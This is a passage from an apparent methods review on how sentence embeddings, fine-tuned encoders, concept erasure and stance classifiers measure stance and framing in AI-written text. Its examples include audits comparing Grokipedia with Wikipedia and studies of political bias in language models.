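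Perhaps opinions on how chatbots should adapt to their users don't divide into two sides as neatly as Kialo's claims do. An encoder that other researchers had tuned to find contradictions also did worse than chance on the chatbot survey, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Training on hard triplets

Blair and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on triplets in which wording and stance point in opposite directions. They collected 2,000 political and social issues and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each, from strongly supportive to strongly opposed. GPT-4o then rewrote opinions from this pool in the same way as for the hard-triplet test. For an original text *a*, an agreeing rewrite *p* and a contradicting rewrite *n*, the training penalty is

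loss = log(1 + e^−(cos(*a*, *p*) − cos(*a*, *n*)))

In the earlier example about religion and politics, the agreeing text had a cosine of 0.82 with the original, and the contradiction had 0.87. The difference of −0.05 gives a loss of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for a tie. Training reduces the loss by raising the agreeing text's cosine relative to the contradiction's. After tuning, the agreeing text had a cosine of 0.81 and the contradiction had 0.79, which is the right order by a narrow margin.

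They also proved why such triplets should help. Suppose a scoring rule adds the stance part of the similarity to λ times the nuisance part. Ordinary cosine has λ = 1. In the worked example with topic, wording and stance parts, the agreeing text gains 0.10 on the contradiction through stance and loses 0.15 through wording, so its lead is

0.10 − 0.15λ

The lead is −0.05 for ordinary cosine and becomes positive when λ is below two thirds. The theorem is that any λ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 gives a lower expected loss than λ = 1 if the nuisance part favors the contradiction on average. An actual encoder has no λ to adjust, so the theorem gives the direction in which training should change the encoder but not the size of the change.

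Training can also go too far, because the loss keeps falling as λ drops slightly below 0, where shared words would make two texts count as less similar. Blair and colleagues therefore stopped training early, after 750 triplets and less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

| Encoder | Ordinary triplets after tuning | Change in points | Hard triplets after tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
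| Sentence-T5-XL | 68.6% | +3.4 | 80.0% | +31.7 |
| e5-large-v2 | 63.0% | +2.6 | 78.7% | +51.9 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 61.1% | +1.9 | 32.8% | +26.5 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 58.6% | +0.8 | 27.4% | +19.2 |

After tuning, the last two encoders still gave the contradiction the higher score about 70 percent of the time. The method therefore needs testing on each encoder, and a large gain alone is not enough.

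Learning to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting habits does not seem to be the main reason for the encoders' scores, even though GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test triplets. Sentence-T5-XL scored 80.3 percent on the same test when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training rewrites, and between 79.2 and 80.6 percent across all the prompts and generators in that comparison.

The smaller gains on ordinary triplets are more relevant to most uses. For Sentence-T5-XL, accuracy rose for 52 percent of participants and fell for 31 percent. When every triplet counts equally, accuracy fell from 69.2 to 61.9 percent on universal basic income and from 69.7 to 65.9 percent on chatbot personalization, although it rose slightly on both when every participant counts equally. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 913 of the remaining errors by cause. It attributed 61 percent to surface similarity, which the training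 was meant to fix, and about 20 percent to participants who had written too little to reveal their preferences.

### A projection learned from votes

When participants have voted on statements, Blair and colleagues found a simpler fix that leaves Sentence-T5-XL unchanged. They project each embedding down to 20 numbers, each a weighted sum of the original entries, and use these to measure the distance between texts. They learn the weights from the votes, so that statements a participant rated higher end up closer to the participant's own text than those rated lower.

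Fitting a separate projection for each of the 11 datasets raised average accuracy on ordinary triplets to 77.6 percent. Accuracy was 81.1 percent on the hard triplets, which the researchers had not used for fitting. In the example about religion and politics, the cosine similarity to the original was now 0.99 for the agreeing text and −0.74 for the contradiction.

The encoder did not change, so the information must already have been in its embeddings. A more flexible nonlinear network did worse, scoring 73.5 percent on ordinary triplets and 66.5 percent on hard ones. The simpler method could find the useful directions from the votes, but there were apparently too few votes to keep the network from overfitting.

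The projection also needs few labels. With about 50 labelled triplets, it outperformed the fine-tuned encoder on ordinary data, and the gains levelled off at about 1,000. Applying it to the fine-tuned encoder instead of the original barely changed accuracy on ordinary triplets (78.0 percent) but raised it to 87.4 percent on hard ones. Blair and colleagues suspect that a projection learned from ordinary votes also picks up some wording that happens to predict them, and that fine-tuning the encoder first partly prevents this.

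Fine-tuning and projection improved the grouping of people less than they improved the ranking of individual statements. The researchers clustered participants from three Remesh discussions by the comments they had written, then compared how often people approved of comments from their own cluster with how often they approved of comments from other clusters. The average gap was 5.6 percentage points with the original embeddings, 6.7 with the fine-tuned ones and 6.6 with the projection.

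A researcher comparing chatbots usually has no votes to use as labels, but annotators could label framing instead. They could read three answers and mark which of the last two shares its framing with the first. A projection fitted to those labels would keep whatever directions predict framing, without anyone having to know them in advance. This is an extrapolation from the results on votes, and it would work only if the embeddings represent framing in a similarly accessible way. Fifty triplets might also be far too few.

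### Is there one direction for disagreement?

Using a separate projection for each topic requires new labels each time. It would be easier if disagreement corresponded to the same direction in the embedding space on every topic. Chang and de Leeuw (2024), in *Searching for Argument-Counterargument Relationships in Vector Embedding Spaces*, looked for such a direction in about 4,000 pairs of arguments and counterarguments from a debate website, using three encoders.

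They subtracted each pair's average from both of its embeddings. This removes what the two texts share, including their topic, and leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If arguments always differed from their counterarguments in the same direction, this direction would account for a large part of the variation.

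The first direction accounted for about 2.4 percent, little more than the second. For comparison, if every topic in the worked example used the same stance direction and the two texts in each pair had unrelated wording, stance would contribute 0.05 to each vector's squared length after the subtraction, and wording would contribute 0.075. The stance direction would then account for 40 percent. Chang and de Leeuw plotted the first two directions and highlighted the pairs about a national minimum wage. Even within that one debate, the lines joining arguments to counterarguments pointed in different directions.

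This is consistent with the success of the projections. Blair and colleagues used labels to find up to 20 useful directions within one topic, while principal component analysis doesn't use labels and finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. A counterargument also responds to a particular point, so it differs from the argument in content as well as stance.

The embeddings of arguments and their counterarguments were related somewhat regularly, but the relationship was more complicated than a single direction. Chang and de Leeuw trained a small neural network to predict the counterargument's embedding from the argument's. On new pairs, the embedding nearest to the prediction belonged to the right counterargument about 40 percent of the time, out of thousands of candidates. When they shuffled the training pairs within each topic, the figure fell to about 6 percent, so the network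 had learned more than the topic. An auditor probably won't find a single "opposition" direction that applies to every political question, and there is even less evidence for a single framing direction.

### When an encoder learns stance and loses topic

Sparacino and colleagues fine-tuned encoders to find arguments for or against a claim, depending on the query. Each training triplet contained a query, an argument with the requested stance, and an argument with the opposite stance. Both arguments were about the same claim, so the encoder could tell them apart only by stance or by accidental differences in wording.

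After training, the share of Qwen3-Embedding-8B's results with the wrong stance fell from 39.7 to 2 percent on held-out claims from the collection used for training, and 95 percent of its results had both the right topic and the right stance. The model had become much more responsive to words such as "rejecting". But passing its results to the unmodified Qwen3 reranker raised the wrong-stance rate to 35.3 percent.

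Retraining also made the encoders return more results that had the requested stance but concerned a different claim, a problem Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. On arguments written by GPT-5, the share of such results rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent for Qwen3 and from 7.5 to 22.6 percent for Instructor-XL. In the researchers' word-removal test, the claim's share of the total effect on Qwen3's scores dropped from about 75 to 64 percent, and the instruction's share grew accordingly.

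They suspected the training data had caused the problem, since no triplet had rewarded the encoder for staying on topic. They therefore built a mixed set of triplets. The wrong answer had the right topic but the wrong stance in a third of them, the right stance but the wrong topic in another third, and the wrong topic and stance in the rest. On a separate test collection, training on the mixed set reduced Qwen3's off-topic results with the requested stance from 11.7 to 9.8 percent.

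They then replaced half of the on-topic wrong answers with rewrites by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rewrites kept much of the original wording and conceded an argument's facts, but denied that those facts supported its conclusion. Training on these rewrites reduced the off-topic figure further, to 7.8 percent, and 84.5 percent of all results were now correct.

The smaller encoders didn't keep both improvements. With mixed data, Instructor-XL's off-topic results fell from 10.1 to 5.1 percent, but its wrong-stance results rose from 17.5 to 31.4 percent, not far below the unmodified encoder's 41.1 percent. BGE-Large showed a similar trade-off. Jørgensen and Breitung (2025) treat this trade-off as a general problem in fine-tuning encoders to separate classes. They score each encoder on how well it separates the classes and how well it preserves similarity in meaning. A researcher who fine-tunes an encoder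 for political text would need at least these two scores.

Losing some sensitivity to topic could matter even when two chatbots have answered the same question, because the choice of subject within an answer is part of its framing. An encoder trained to give less weight to topic could place an answer about border crime closer to one about farm labour, at least if both take the same side. Sparacino and colleagues measured only whether an argument concerned the right claim, so their results don't show whether this happens.

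### Erasing the source of a text

Linear concept erasure works in the opposite way. It removes an unwanted property from embeddings instead of strengthening a wanted one. Fan and colleagues used it to remove information about a text's source or language. They label every text with its source, find the part of the embeddings that is linearly related to those labels, and subtract it. For two sources the adjustment takes the form

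adjusted *x* = *x* − (*w*·(*x* − *m*)) *d*

where *m* is the average of all the embeddings and *d* is the difference between the two sources' averages. The weights *w* determine how much of *d* to subtract from each text. The method chooses them so that the sources end up with equal averages and the embeddings otherwise change as little as possible.

In one test, Fan and colleagues clustered congressional bill summaries and newspaper articles that human coders had sorted into 21 policy categories. With the original embeddings, many clusters consisted mostly of bills or mostly of articles. Erasing information about the source from the embeddings made the clusters match the policy categories better for all ten encoders. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the share of texts that belonged to their cluster's most common category rose from 36.5 to 50.4 percent.

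The gains were larger when language was erased. When multilingual E5-large was used to search for the German or Italian counterpart of each summary of a Swiss court decision, the right text came first 17.5 percent of the time before erasure and 82.6 percent afterwards.

Labelling each chatbot answer with the model that wrote it, then erasing that label from the embeddings to remove house style, would also remove average differences in framing. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the version of erasure used here, proves that no linear classifier can recover a label better than constant guessing if and only if every labelled group has the same average embedding. Erasing the model label therefore makes the two models' average embeddings identical. If one model stressed costs more than the other on average, that difference would disappear along with the style.

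Pooling answers to several questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one entry of the embedding records how much an answer stresses costs, and style perfectly identifies which model wrote each answer. Erasure then amounts to subtracting each model's average across all questions. The example below shows the result, using invented values and equal numbers of answers to two questions.

| Emphasis on costs | Minimum wage | Immigration | Average |
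|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, before erasure | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Model 2, before erasure | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Model 1, after erasure | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Model 2, after erasure | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

On the minimum wage, the gap between the models shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. On immigration, the gap changes sign, so model 1 appears to stress costs less than model 2 when it actually stressed them more. Fan and colleagues warn that erasing a label can distort the remaining content if the two are related. A researcher who thinks two models frame issues differently is assuming such a relationship.

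A better approach might be to learn the adjustment from texts in which the models differ in style but can't differ much in political framing, such as answers to questions about cooking or paraphrases of the same political texts. The researcher would then apply the adjustment to the models' political answers. Fan and colleagues applied adjustments learned on one collection to other legal and news texts, and two encoders performed about as well as before on standard tests. That is some evidence that applying an adjustment to new texts does little general damage. It doesn't show that an adjustment learned from recipes would remove the style of a model's political answers, because a model may add disclaimers on abortion that it never adds to a recipe.

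Some habits are both style and framing. If a model always puts objections last, removing that habit from the embeddings also removes a difference in how prominent the objections are. The researcher could test the adjustment by having each model answer the same question in several assigned frames. A classifier using the adjusted embeddings should still be able to identify the frame but not the model.

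Erasure also needs enough texts from each source. Fan and colleagues found no improvement on English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a handful of texts. An audit with only a few answers from each of many models could have the same problem. Fan and colleagues also found erasure less useful for comparing summaries of US court cases when relevance depended on how a text combined facts, judgments and framing.

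### Why a repair for stance may weaken framing

Each of the fine-tuning methods trains the encoder to place texts that agree close together, even if they give different reasons. On Kialo, answers A and B to the minimum-wage question would form an agreeing pair, because both support an increase, one for fairness and the other for productivity. In Sparacino and colleagues' data, when a query requests support for a claim, any argument for that claim is a correct result, whatever its grounds. Blair and colleagues even told GPT-4o to give the agreeing text different "vocabulary, framing, and sentence structure". The training rewards the encoder for placing that text close to the original, and therefore for ignoring the change in framing.

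An encoder adjusted to detect stance may therefore become less sensitive to framing. It should move A and B closer together, because they agree about the policy, and A and C further apart, because they disagree. If a frame is a dimension of an issue, both changes are wrong, since A and C share the fairness frame and A and B don't. If a frame carries a viewpoint, separating A from C is right, but moving A closer to B is still wrong.

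This is an inference, because Blair and colleagues tested whether their encoder predicted agreement, and none of the other experiments here measured sensitivity to framing before and after tuning. The loss of sensitivity could also be small. They asked GPT-4o to preserve the writer's values as well as the stance, so an appeal to fairness may often have survived the rewriting, and their training was short. The projections learned from votes might also retain some framing, because people may reject a statement on their own side if they dislike its reasons.

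One of Blair and colleagues' experiments suggests a way to reduce the conflict. They replaced the reworded and reframed agreeing texts with near-copies of the originals and kept the contradictions as they were. Neither rewrite then needed a new frame, so the training no longer directly rewarded the encoder for ignoring changes in framing. Sentence-T5-XL still reached 78.9 percent on the hard triplets, compared with 79.9 percent for the full method on the same opinions. Accuracy fell somewhat more on ordinary triplets, from 68.5 to 66.8 percent. Whether this version preserves more sensitivity to framing remains untested, but a researcher could check by comparing how much each encoder's cosine similarity falls when only an answer's frame changes.

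Training an encoder for framing would require different triplets. If answer A were the original, the encoder would learn to place it closer to a text that appeals to fairness in different words, and farther from one that supports the increase in nearly the same words but cites profit. Such an encoder might in turn lose sensitivity to stance. The aims of detecting framing and detecting stance conflict most clearly in the search for counterarguments. In *Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge*, Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein (2018) hypothesize that the best counterargument raises the same aspects as the argument but takes the opposite stance. They therefore model similarity and dissimilarity together.

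*From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) keeps such differences visible by representing each argument as a list of stance values, one for each of several concepts specific to the issue. Suppose the concepts are a higher minimum wage, fairness to workers and business productivity, with 1 for a favorable view and 0 where the text expresses none. Answer A would be (1, 1, 0) and answer B (1, 0, 1), which shows that both support a higher minimum wage, A on grounds of fairness and B on grounds of productivity. However, someone has to choose the concepts first, and the comparison would miss any reason not among them.

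## Audits of AI-written text that used similarity scores

Several teams have used unmodified encoders to compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, and its language model Grok writes the articles. The two encyclopedias make a useful test case because researchers can match articles by title, which keeps the topic the same, and because other teams have measured the political leaning or framing of both more directly.

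### The first large comparison

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles in late October 2025, nearly the whole site, and matched them to Wikipedia articles with the same titles. They split each article into chunks of 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 100 tokens, and embedded the chunks with Google's EmbeddingGemma. For each pair of articles, they computed the cosine similarity between every Wikipedia chunk and every Grokipedia chunk, then used the closest matches.

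About 56 percent of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia under a Creative Commons licence. These articles had a mean similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, compared with 0.77 for the rest. The mean was 0.73 for 2,056 articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics and 0.82 for other articles.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found examples of Grok reframing controversial subjects, but the 0.73 does not establish a general pattern. In one example, Wikipedia's account of media bias in the United States traces a history from partisan newspapers to the internet, while Grokipedia's defines the subject as a "left-liberal slant" in mainstream news. Triedman and Mantzarlis picked their examples from highly dissimilar pairs and say there are far too few to support a conclusion. They also warn that the measure can miss subtler reframing, such as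 a single changed word or a switch from active to passive voice. They did not have people code the articles' framing.

Using the closest matches also hides some larger changes. Suppose a Wikipedia biography has one chunk about a scandal and nine about the person's career, while Grokipedia's version has five of each. All five scandal chunks may closely match Wikipedia's one, so the average can stay high even though Grokipedia gives the scandal five times the space. Moving the scandal from the end of the article to the introduction would also barely affect the score. Entman counted repetition and placement among the ways to make a point salient.

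### Rewriting, licence and length

The similarity gap between controversial and other articles may reflect how many articles Grok rewrote more than how it rewrote them. Of the controversial articles, 93.1 percent lacked the licence notice, compared with about 44 percent of all articles. (Triedman and Mantzarlis compare the 93.1 percent with 56 percent, but that is the share of articles that have the notice.) If articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and those without it 0.77, whatever their subject, the controversial articles would average 0.78 and the whole site 0.84, a gap of 0.06, or about two thirds of the reported 0.09. The calculation is rough, and the notice is an imperfect marker of rewriting because some articles without it copy Wikipedia word for word, including one on an Indian power station that repeats a typo.

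Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, modelled which Wikipedia articles Grok rewrote. The number of references was the strongest predictor, though recent edits and reverted edits also raised the chance of a rewrite. Grok may have rewritten some articles because they were controversial, but a well-referenced article on an uncontroversial subject was also a likely candidate for rewriting, and so for a low similarity score.

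The effect of length on similarity scores depends on how researchers match the chunks of two articles. Suppose Grokipedia closely paraphrases all ten chunks of a Wikipedia article, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 each, and adds ten new chunks whose best matches score 0.60. The average is 0.95 if researchers find the best match for each Wikipedia chunk, but 0.775 if they find the best match for each Grokipedia chunk.

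In *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) matched whole sections of Grokipedia articles, instead of chunks, to sections of the corresponding Wikipedia articles. They compared six pairs of articles, on abortion, cannabis legalization, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. Similarity declined from the early sections to the later ones and was lower overall than in 100 randomly chosen pairs. They conclude that political controversy plays a key part in how the two encyclopedias frame their content. But a random sample would contain many more lightly adapted articles than a sample of controversial topics, so the lower similarity could also be due to heavier rewriting.

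The six Grokipedia articles averaged about 11,100 words and their Wikipedia counterparts about 6,700, but they had similar numbers of sections. A typical Grokipedia section therefore had about 400 words and a typical Wikipedia section about 250. A difference in length can itself affect cosine similarity. Eibl and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may overlook tone and emphasis. They also write that they computed the embeddings with GPT-5, a text-generating model, so it isn't clear which embedding model produced the scores.

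*Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions* (Batzdorfer and Tölkes, 2026) shows how easily a measure of political subject matter can be mistaken for a measure of framing. Batzdorfer and Tölkes compared 1,387 articles about American and German cities and found a mean cosine of 0.943. They averaged the embeddings of all the sentences in an article, which tends to raise scores, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.77 for Triedman and Mantzarlis's unlicensed articles.

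Batzdorfer and Tölkes then used a classifier to score how strongly each article concerned refugees, asylum or shelter policy. Across cities, a higher score for the Grokipedia article went with a smaller distance from Wikipedia (coefficient −0.089). Within cities over time, a rise in the score went with a larger distance (0.203). They interpret the second result as evidence that changes in political framing make the two encyclopedias diverge. But an article can mention asylum under any framing, and the sign of the relationship depends on the statistical model. They also say that more research is needed on whether embeddings are a valid way to judge neutrality.

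### What eight similarity measures had in common

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, used eight measures to compare 17,790 article pairs drawn from Wikipedia's most-edited pages. On average, embedding cosine similarity was 0.86 and style similarity was 0.88, but overlap in three-word sequences was only 0.37. These averages combine two groups of articles, one that stays very close to Wikipedia and one that departs from it.

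In a follow-up, *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) used principal component analysis to combine the eight measures into one score, which accounted for 94 percent of their variation. If they first put the measures on a common scale, as is usual, the measures' squared correlations with the combined score average 0.94. The embedding cosine therefore probably ranked the article pairs in much the same order as a count of shared phrases would. In this collection, the cosine seems mostly to have measured how much of Wikipedia's text Grok had kept.

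The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to politics. The averages below list Wikipedia first and Grokipedia second.

| | Similar pairs (6,089) | Divergent pairs (11,701) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 5,062 and 5,125 | 6,915 and 8,983 |
| School grade needed to read the text | 10.2 and 10.0 | 10.9 and 16.9 |
| References per 1,000 words | 34 and 21 | 35 and 21 |

In the divergent pairs, Grokipedia's articles were 30 percent longer and six grade levels harder to read. Differences like these could lower cosine similarity even if the framing stayed the same. Yasseri and Mohammadi state that their similarity measures do not capture ideological framing.

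An audit comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia scored each article by the political leaning of the news outlets it cites. When the paired articles were similar, their scores were usually close. When they diverged, Grokipedia's sources were further to the right on average, although many articles shifted to the left. Pairs with low similarity were therefore more likely to differ in the political leaning of their sources, but the similarity score didn't show the direction of the difference.

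This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether similarity predicts a political difference, but the test is indirect, since a writer can cite a left-leaning newspaper to rebut it. An article that copies Wikipedia's text will also tend to keep some of its sources, which partly explains why similar pairs show only a small shift in sources. Similarity and the shift in sources were also only loosely related across subjects. Geography and politics were among the areas where the texts differed most but not among those where sources shifted most to the right, while the reverse was true of literature and art.

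### Studies that labelled leaning or framing directly

Eibl and colleagues also ran a political classifier on every sentence of their six pairs of articles. Its developers trained it on about 360,000 newspaper articles to score text from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles in both encyclopedias scored left of centre, but Grokipedia's scored further right on all six topics, reaching about 0.6 on cannabis and gun control.

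The study also examined the first 18 percent of each article, roughly the share of a web page that people read, and measured how near the top the left- and right-leaning sentences were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the encyclopedias differed by an average of 0.07 in their placement of left-leaning sentences and 0.28 in their placement of right-leaning ones. Matching sections by similarity would largely miss this difference in prominence.

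The classifier may have responded to the views an article reports rather than to how the article presents them. One Wikipedia sentence it labelled as right-leaning says that the philosopher Michael Huemer argues gun control may be morally wrong. Eibl and colleagues did not have people check the labels on encyclopedia text.

Hadad and colleagues came closest to labelling framing itself. They began with 395 pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories and compared the Wikipedia and Grokipedia introductions of the 374 that were long enough. They used a small language model, gemma3:4b, to label whether each sentence praised its subject and whether it focused on disputes. The rank correlation between the two encyclopedias' shares of praising sentences was 0.47 for US politics, 0.54 for conspiracy theories and 0.65 for geopolitics. For sentences focused on disputes, the correlations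 were 0.41, 0.47 and 0.65.

Such correlations can miss a uniform shift. If every Grokipedia introduction had 20 percentage points more praise than Wikipedia's, the correlation would still be 1. Hadad and colleagues did find more praise and less conflict in Grokipedia's introductions than in Wikipedia's for a number of US politics articles, including those on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth. Triedman and Mantzarlis had noticed that Grokipedia gave more prominence to controversies in its articles on the Democrat Pramila Jayapal and the British Labour leader Keir Starmer. Both observations could be right if Grokipedia's treatment depends on the politician. Hadad and colleagues chose their labelling model by looking over its results, and report no comparison with human coding of the frames.

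*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested whether articles treat members of government differently depending on their politics. Four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok itself) rated whole articles about 1,394 members of government from around the world on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". They rated 39 percent of Grokipedia articles and 30 percent of Wikipedia articles as biased for or against their subject.

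Vlahos and colleagues then related the ratings to experts' assessments of each politician's party. For politicians whose parties were one standard deviation further right on economics but alike on the other eight dimensions, the gap between the Grokipedia and Wikipedia ratings was 0.23 points more in Grokipedia's favour. With one standard deviation more support for LGBT equality, the gap was 0.17 points further towards Wikipedia. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia further from neutral on average.

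The levels are much less certain than the comparison. Claude rated only 25 percent of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87 percent neutral. Agreement among the four raters was 0.403, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Vlahos and colleagues write that they have not yet verified whether the ratings match those of human annotators.

### Did low similarity predict different framing?

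The most detailed evidence on individual politicians comes from Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*. They compared biographies of 1,162 American politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. An article's lean is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences.

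In February, 89 percent of the Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. The average shift for Democrats was 0.001. If cosine similarity detected such differences, Republicans' articles should have been less similar to Wikipedia's than Democrats' were. Triedman and Mantzarlis found average similarities below 0.8 for members of both Congress and the British Parliament, and mention variation between parties only in Britain. Their samples and dates differ from Koch and Posztos's, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that similarity scores didn't reflect a large difference between the parties.

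Grok changed the Democrats' biographies too. The average probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives rose by 0.044, and the average probability that the author supports liberals rose by 0.043. The two changes almost cancelled out, which cosine similarity would not show.

The average for Democrats also hides a pattern that depends on ideology. For 1,022 politicians, Koch and Posztos had a left–right score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 to 1. The shift between the encyclopedias followed the line

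shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

A politician with an ideology score of 0.5 would have a rightward shift of about 0.18, and one with a score of −0.5 would have a leftward shift of about 0.05. Grokipedia makes liberals look somewhat more liberal and conservatives much more conservative. The lean rose about twice as steeply with ideology on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and the result was roughly the same in the third of pairs closest in length. Length therefore doesn't explain the result, though it might explain a difference in cosine similarity.

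Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish taking sides from describing someone's positions. If Grokipedia wrote more about what politicians believe, conservatives' biographies would score further right and liberals' further left, even if the prose were neutral. In a partial check, they found that phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's Republican biographies, but neutral descriptions of Republican positions could also use those phrases. They conclude that people would have to label individual sentences to settle the question.

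### Similar texts with different framing

Two sentences can frame nearly the same facts differently. Wikipedia and Grokipedia each have a sentence about how Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed the "Heartbeat Bill" in April 2019, prohibiting abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detected. Grokipedia's sentence first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate" and adds that a heartbeat is typically detected around six weeks of pregnancy. Koch and Posztos's classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

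Those probabilities are far too extreme to take literally, and a reader could see the added phrase as plain description. But the phrase changes the sentence's emphasis by presenting the signing as the act of a committed campaigner. Koch and Posztos don't report a cosine similarity for the pair, but most encoders would probably give it a high one because the sentences share nearly all their facts and many of their words.

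Hadad and colleagues found a similar contrast across whole articles. They used a program to extract who acts on whom in each article and whether each action is supportive, hostile or neutral, then built networks from the results. The networks were largely the same in the two encyclopedias, and the balance of support and hostility changed little for more than three quarters of the people and organizations examined. Yet several introductions to articles on US politics differed clearly in how much they praised their subjects. Two articles can therefore describe mostly the same events and relationships but evaluate a person differently.

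None of these studies had people code the framing of high-similarity pairs, so they can't show how often such pairs differ in framing. Mohammadi and Yasseri's finding that similar pairs cite similar sources doesn't settle the question, because an article can use a phrase such as "a longstanding pro-life advocate" without citing a new source. Researchers could start by computing the cosine similarity of each pair of articles in Koch and Posztos's study and checking how much the lean varies among pairs with nearly the same score. They would need to measure similarity and lean on the same version of Grokipedia. In the articles that Vlahos and colleagues examined, the average length fell from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2, so similarity scores from October 2025 are a poor guide to the text that later studies labelled.

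### Comparing answers with texts for and against

An audit of chatbots can use similarity to show which side of an issue an answer leans toward, by comparing the answer with reference texts from both sides. Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with news headlines in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked eleven open models to write 1,000 headlines on each of 14 topics, and measured stance on ten of those topics. Each model also wrote headlines for and against a position, such as support for same-sex marriage, as its own reference texts.

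For each ordinary headline *y*, they used Sentence-BERT to find the closest headline in favour, *p*, and the closest one against, *q*. The model's stance is the average over all its headlines of

cos(*y*, *p*) − cos(*y*, *q*)

If a headline's cosine similarity is 0.75 to the supporting references and 0.67 to the opposing ones, it scores 0.08 towards support. A positive average across headlines means the model leans towards support, and a negative average means it leans towards opposition. Subtracting also removes much of the effect of what the two sets of references share, including the topic and the model's usual style, which would otherwise dominate the score.

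The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of wording that differs between the two sets. For example, the invented headline "Court strikes down same-sex marriage ban" is good news for supporters of same-sex marriage, but its closest match might be "Voters back same-sex marriage ban". An encoder that ranks contradictions above paraphrases in hard triplets could easily make this mistake. Averaging over 1,000 headlines would reduce the effect only if such errors were about equally common in both directions.

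Large samples also make it easy to find a stance, even a very slight one. Bang and colleagues labelled a model neutral on a topic if the difference was not statistically significant at the 0.01 level, and only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and topic were neutral by this test. If the difference varied between headlines with a standard deviation of 0.10, an average of about 0.008 across 1,000 independent headlines would be significant, though few readers would notice so slight a lean. The models also wrote their headlines in lists of ten, and headlines in the same list may resemble one another, which would make the test overstate the significance of the difference.

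Scores for different models are not strictly comparable either, because each model generated its own references. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 23 percentage points in favour of same-sex marriage, and the 7-billion version scored 3.3. Some of that gap could come from how different each version's two sets of reference headlines were. Bang and colleagues accept that the references might not be equally extreme, but they wanted the references to reflect what each model had learned about a topic. A shared set would make the scores easier to compare, but differences in the models' styles would affect the scores again.

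The main text compares the overall results with earlier studies that found a liberal lean in language models, but it does not report any check of the stance scores against human labels. Agreement on the overall lean is weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate, because many scores on single topics could be wrong without changing the overall lean.

Bang and colleagues measured the content and style of framing separately, without using distance for either. For content, they recorded which of the 15 general policy frames a headline used and which people, places and institutions it mentioned. For style, they used a classifier to label the headline as positive, negative or neutral about them.

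These measures picked up differences between models with the same stance. Both versions of Llama 2 supported same-sex marriage, but 32 percent of the larger one's headlines on the subject mentioned legalization, compared with 15 percent of the smaller one's. The smaller version named the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model. A stance score would place both models on the same side but would not show the smaller one's emphasis on the courts. These results come from headlines, which usually make a single point. In a balanced answer of several paragraphs, the arguments for and against could make the embedding similar to both sets of references, giving a score near zero whichever side the answer stressed.

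## Stance classifiers and language models as judges

Researchers can ask a specific question about each answer, such as whether it supports raising the minimum wage, instead of measuring how similar two answers are overall. Anyone can check the resulting labels. If a program labels answer C as supportive, a reader will see the mistake, but the reader can't tell from the text whether the cosine similarity between A and C should be 0.85 or 0.95. The labels also show which answer supports the policy and which opposes it.

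Stance classifiers and LLM judges both assign stance labels. They make their own errors, and even an accurate label leaves out much of an answer's framing.

### How a program scores an answer

*PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) used a natural language inference model as its classifier. Developers train such a model to classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given answer A and the statement "The city should raise the minimum wage", it might assign a probability of 0.93 to "implies" and 0.02 to "contradicts", with roughly the reverse for answer C (invented numbers). Sentence-BERT's general-purpose model learned from similar data, but with an inference model the researcher uses the classification itself rather than a distance between embeddings.

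Kabir and colleagues asked 12 language models to respond freely to 19 economic statements, then repeated each statement with an argument for it and with an argument against it. The left-leaning models switched sides under this pressure in 52 percent of model-topic combinations, so a label from a single prompt may not show a settled position. The study also uses only two labels, agreement and disagreement. One response in the paper begins "Protectionism can be a controversial topic", and neither label fits an answer that continues that way.

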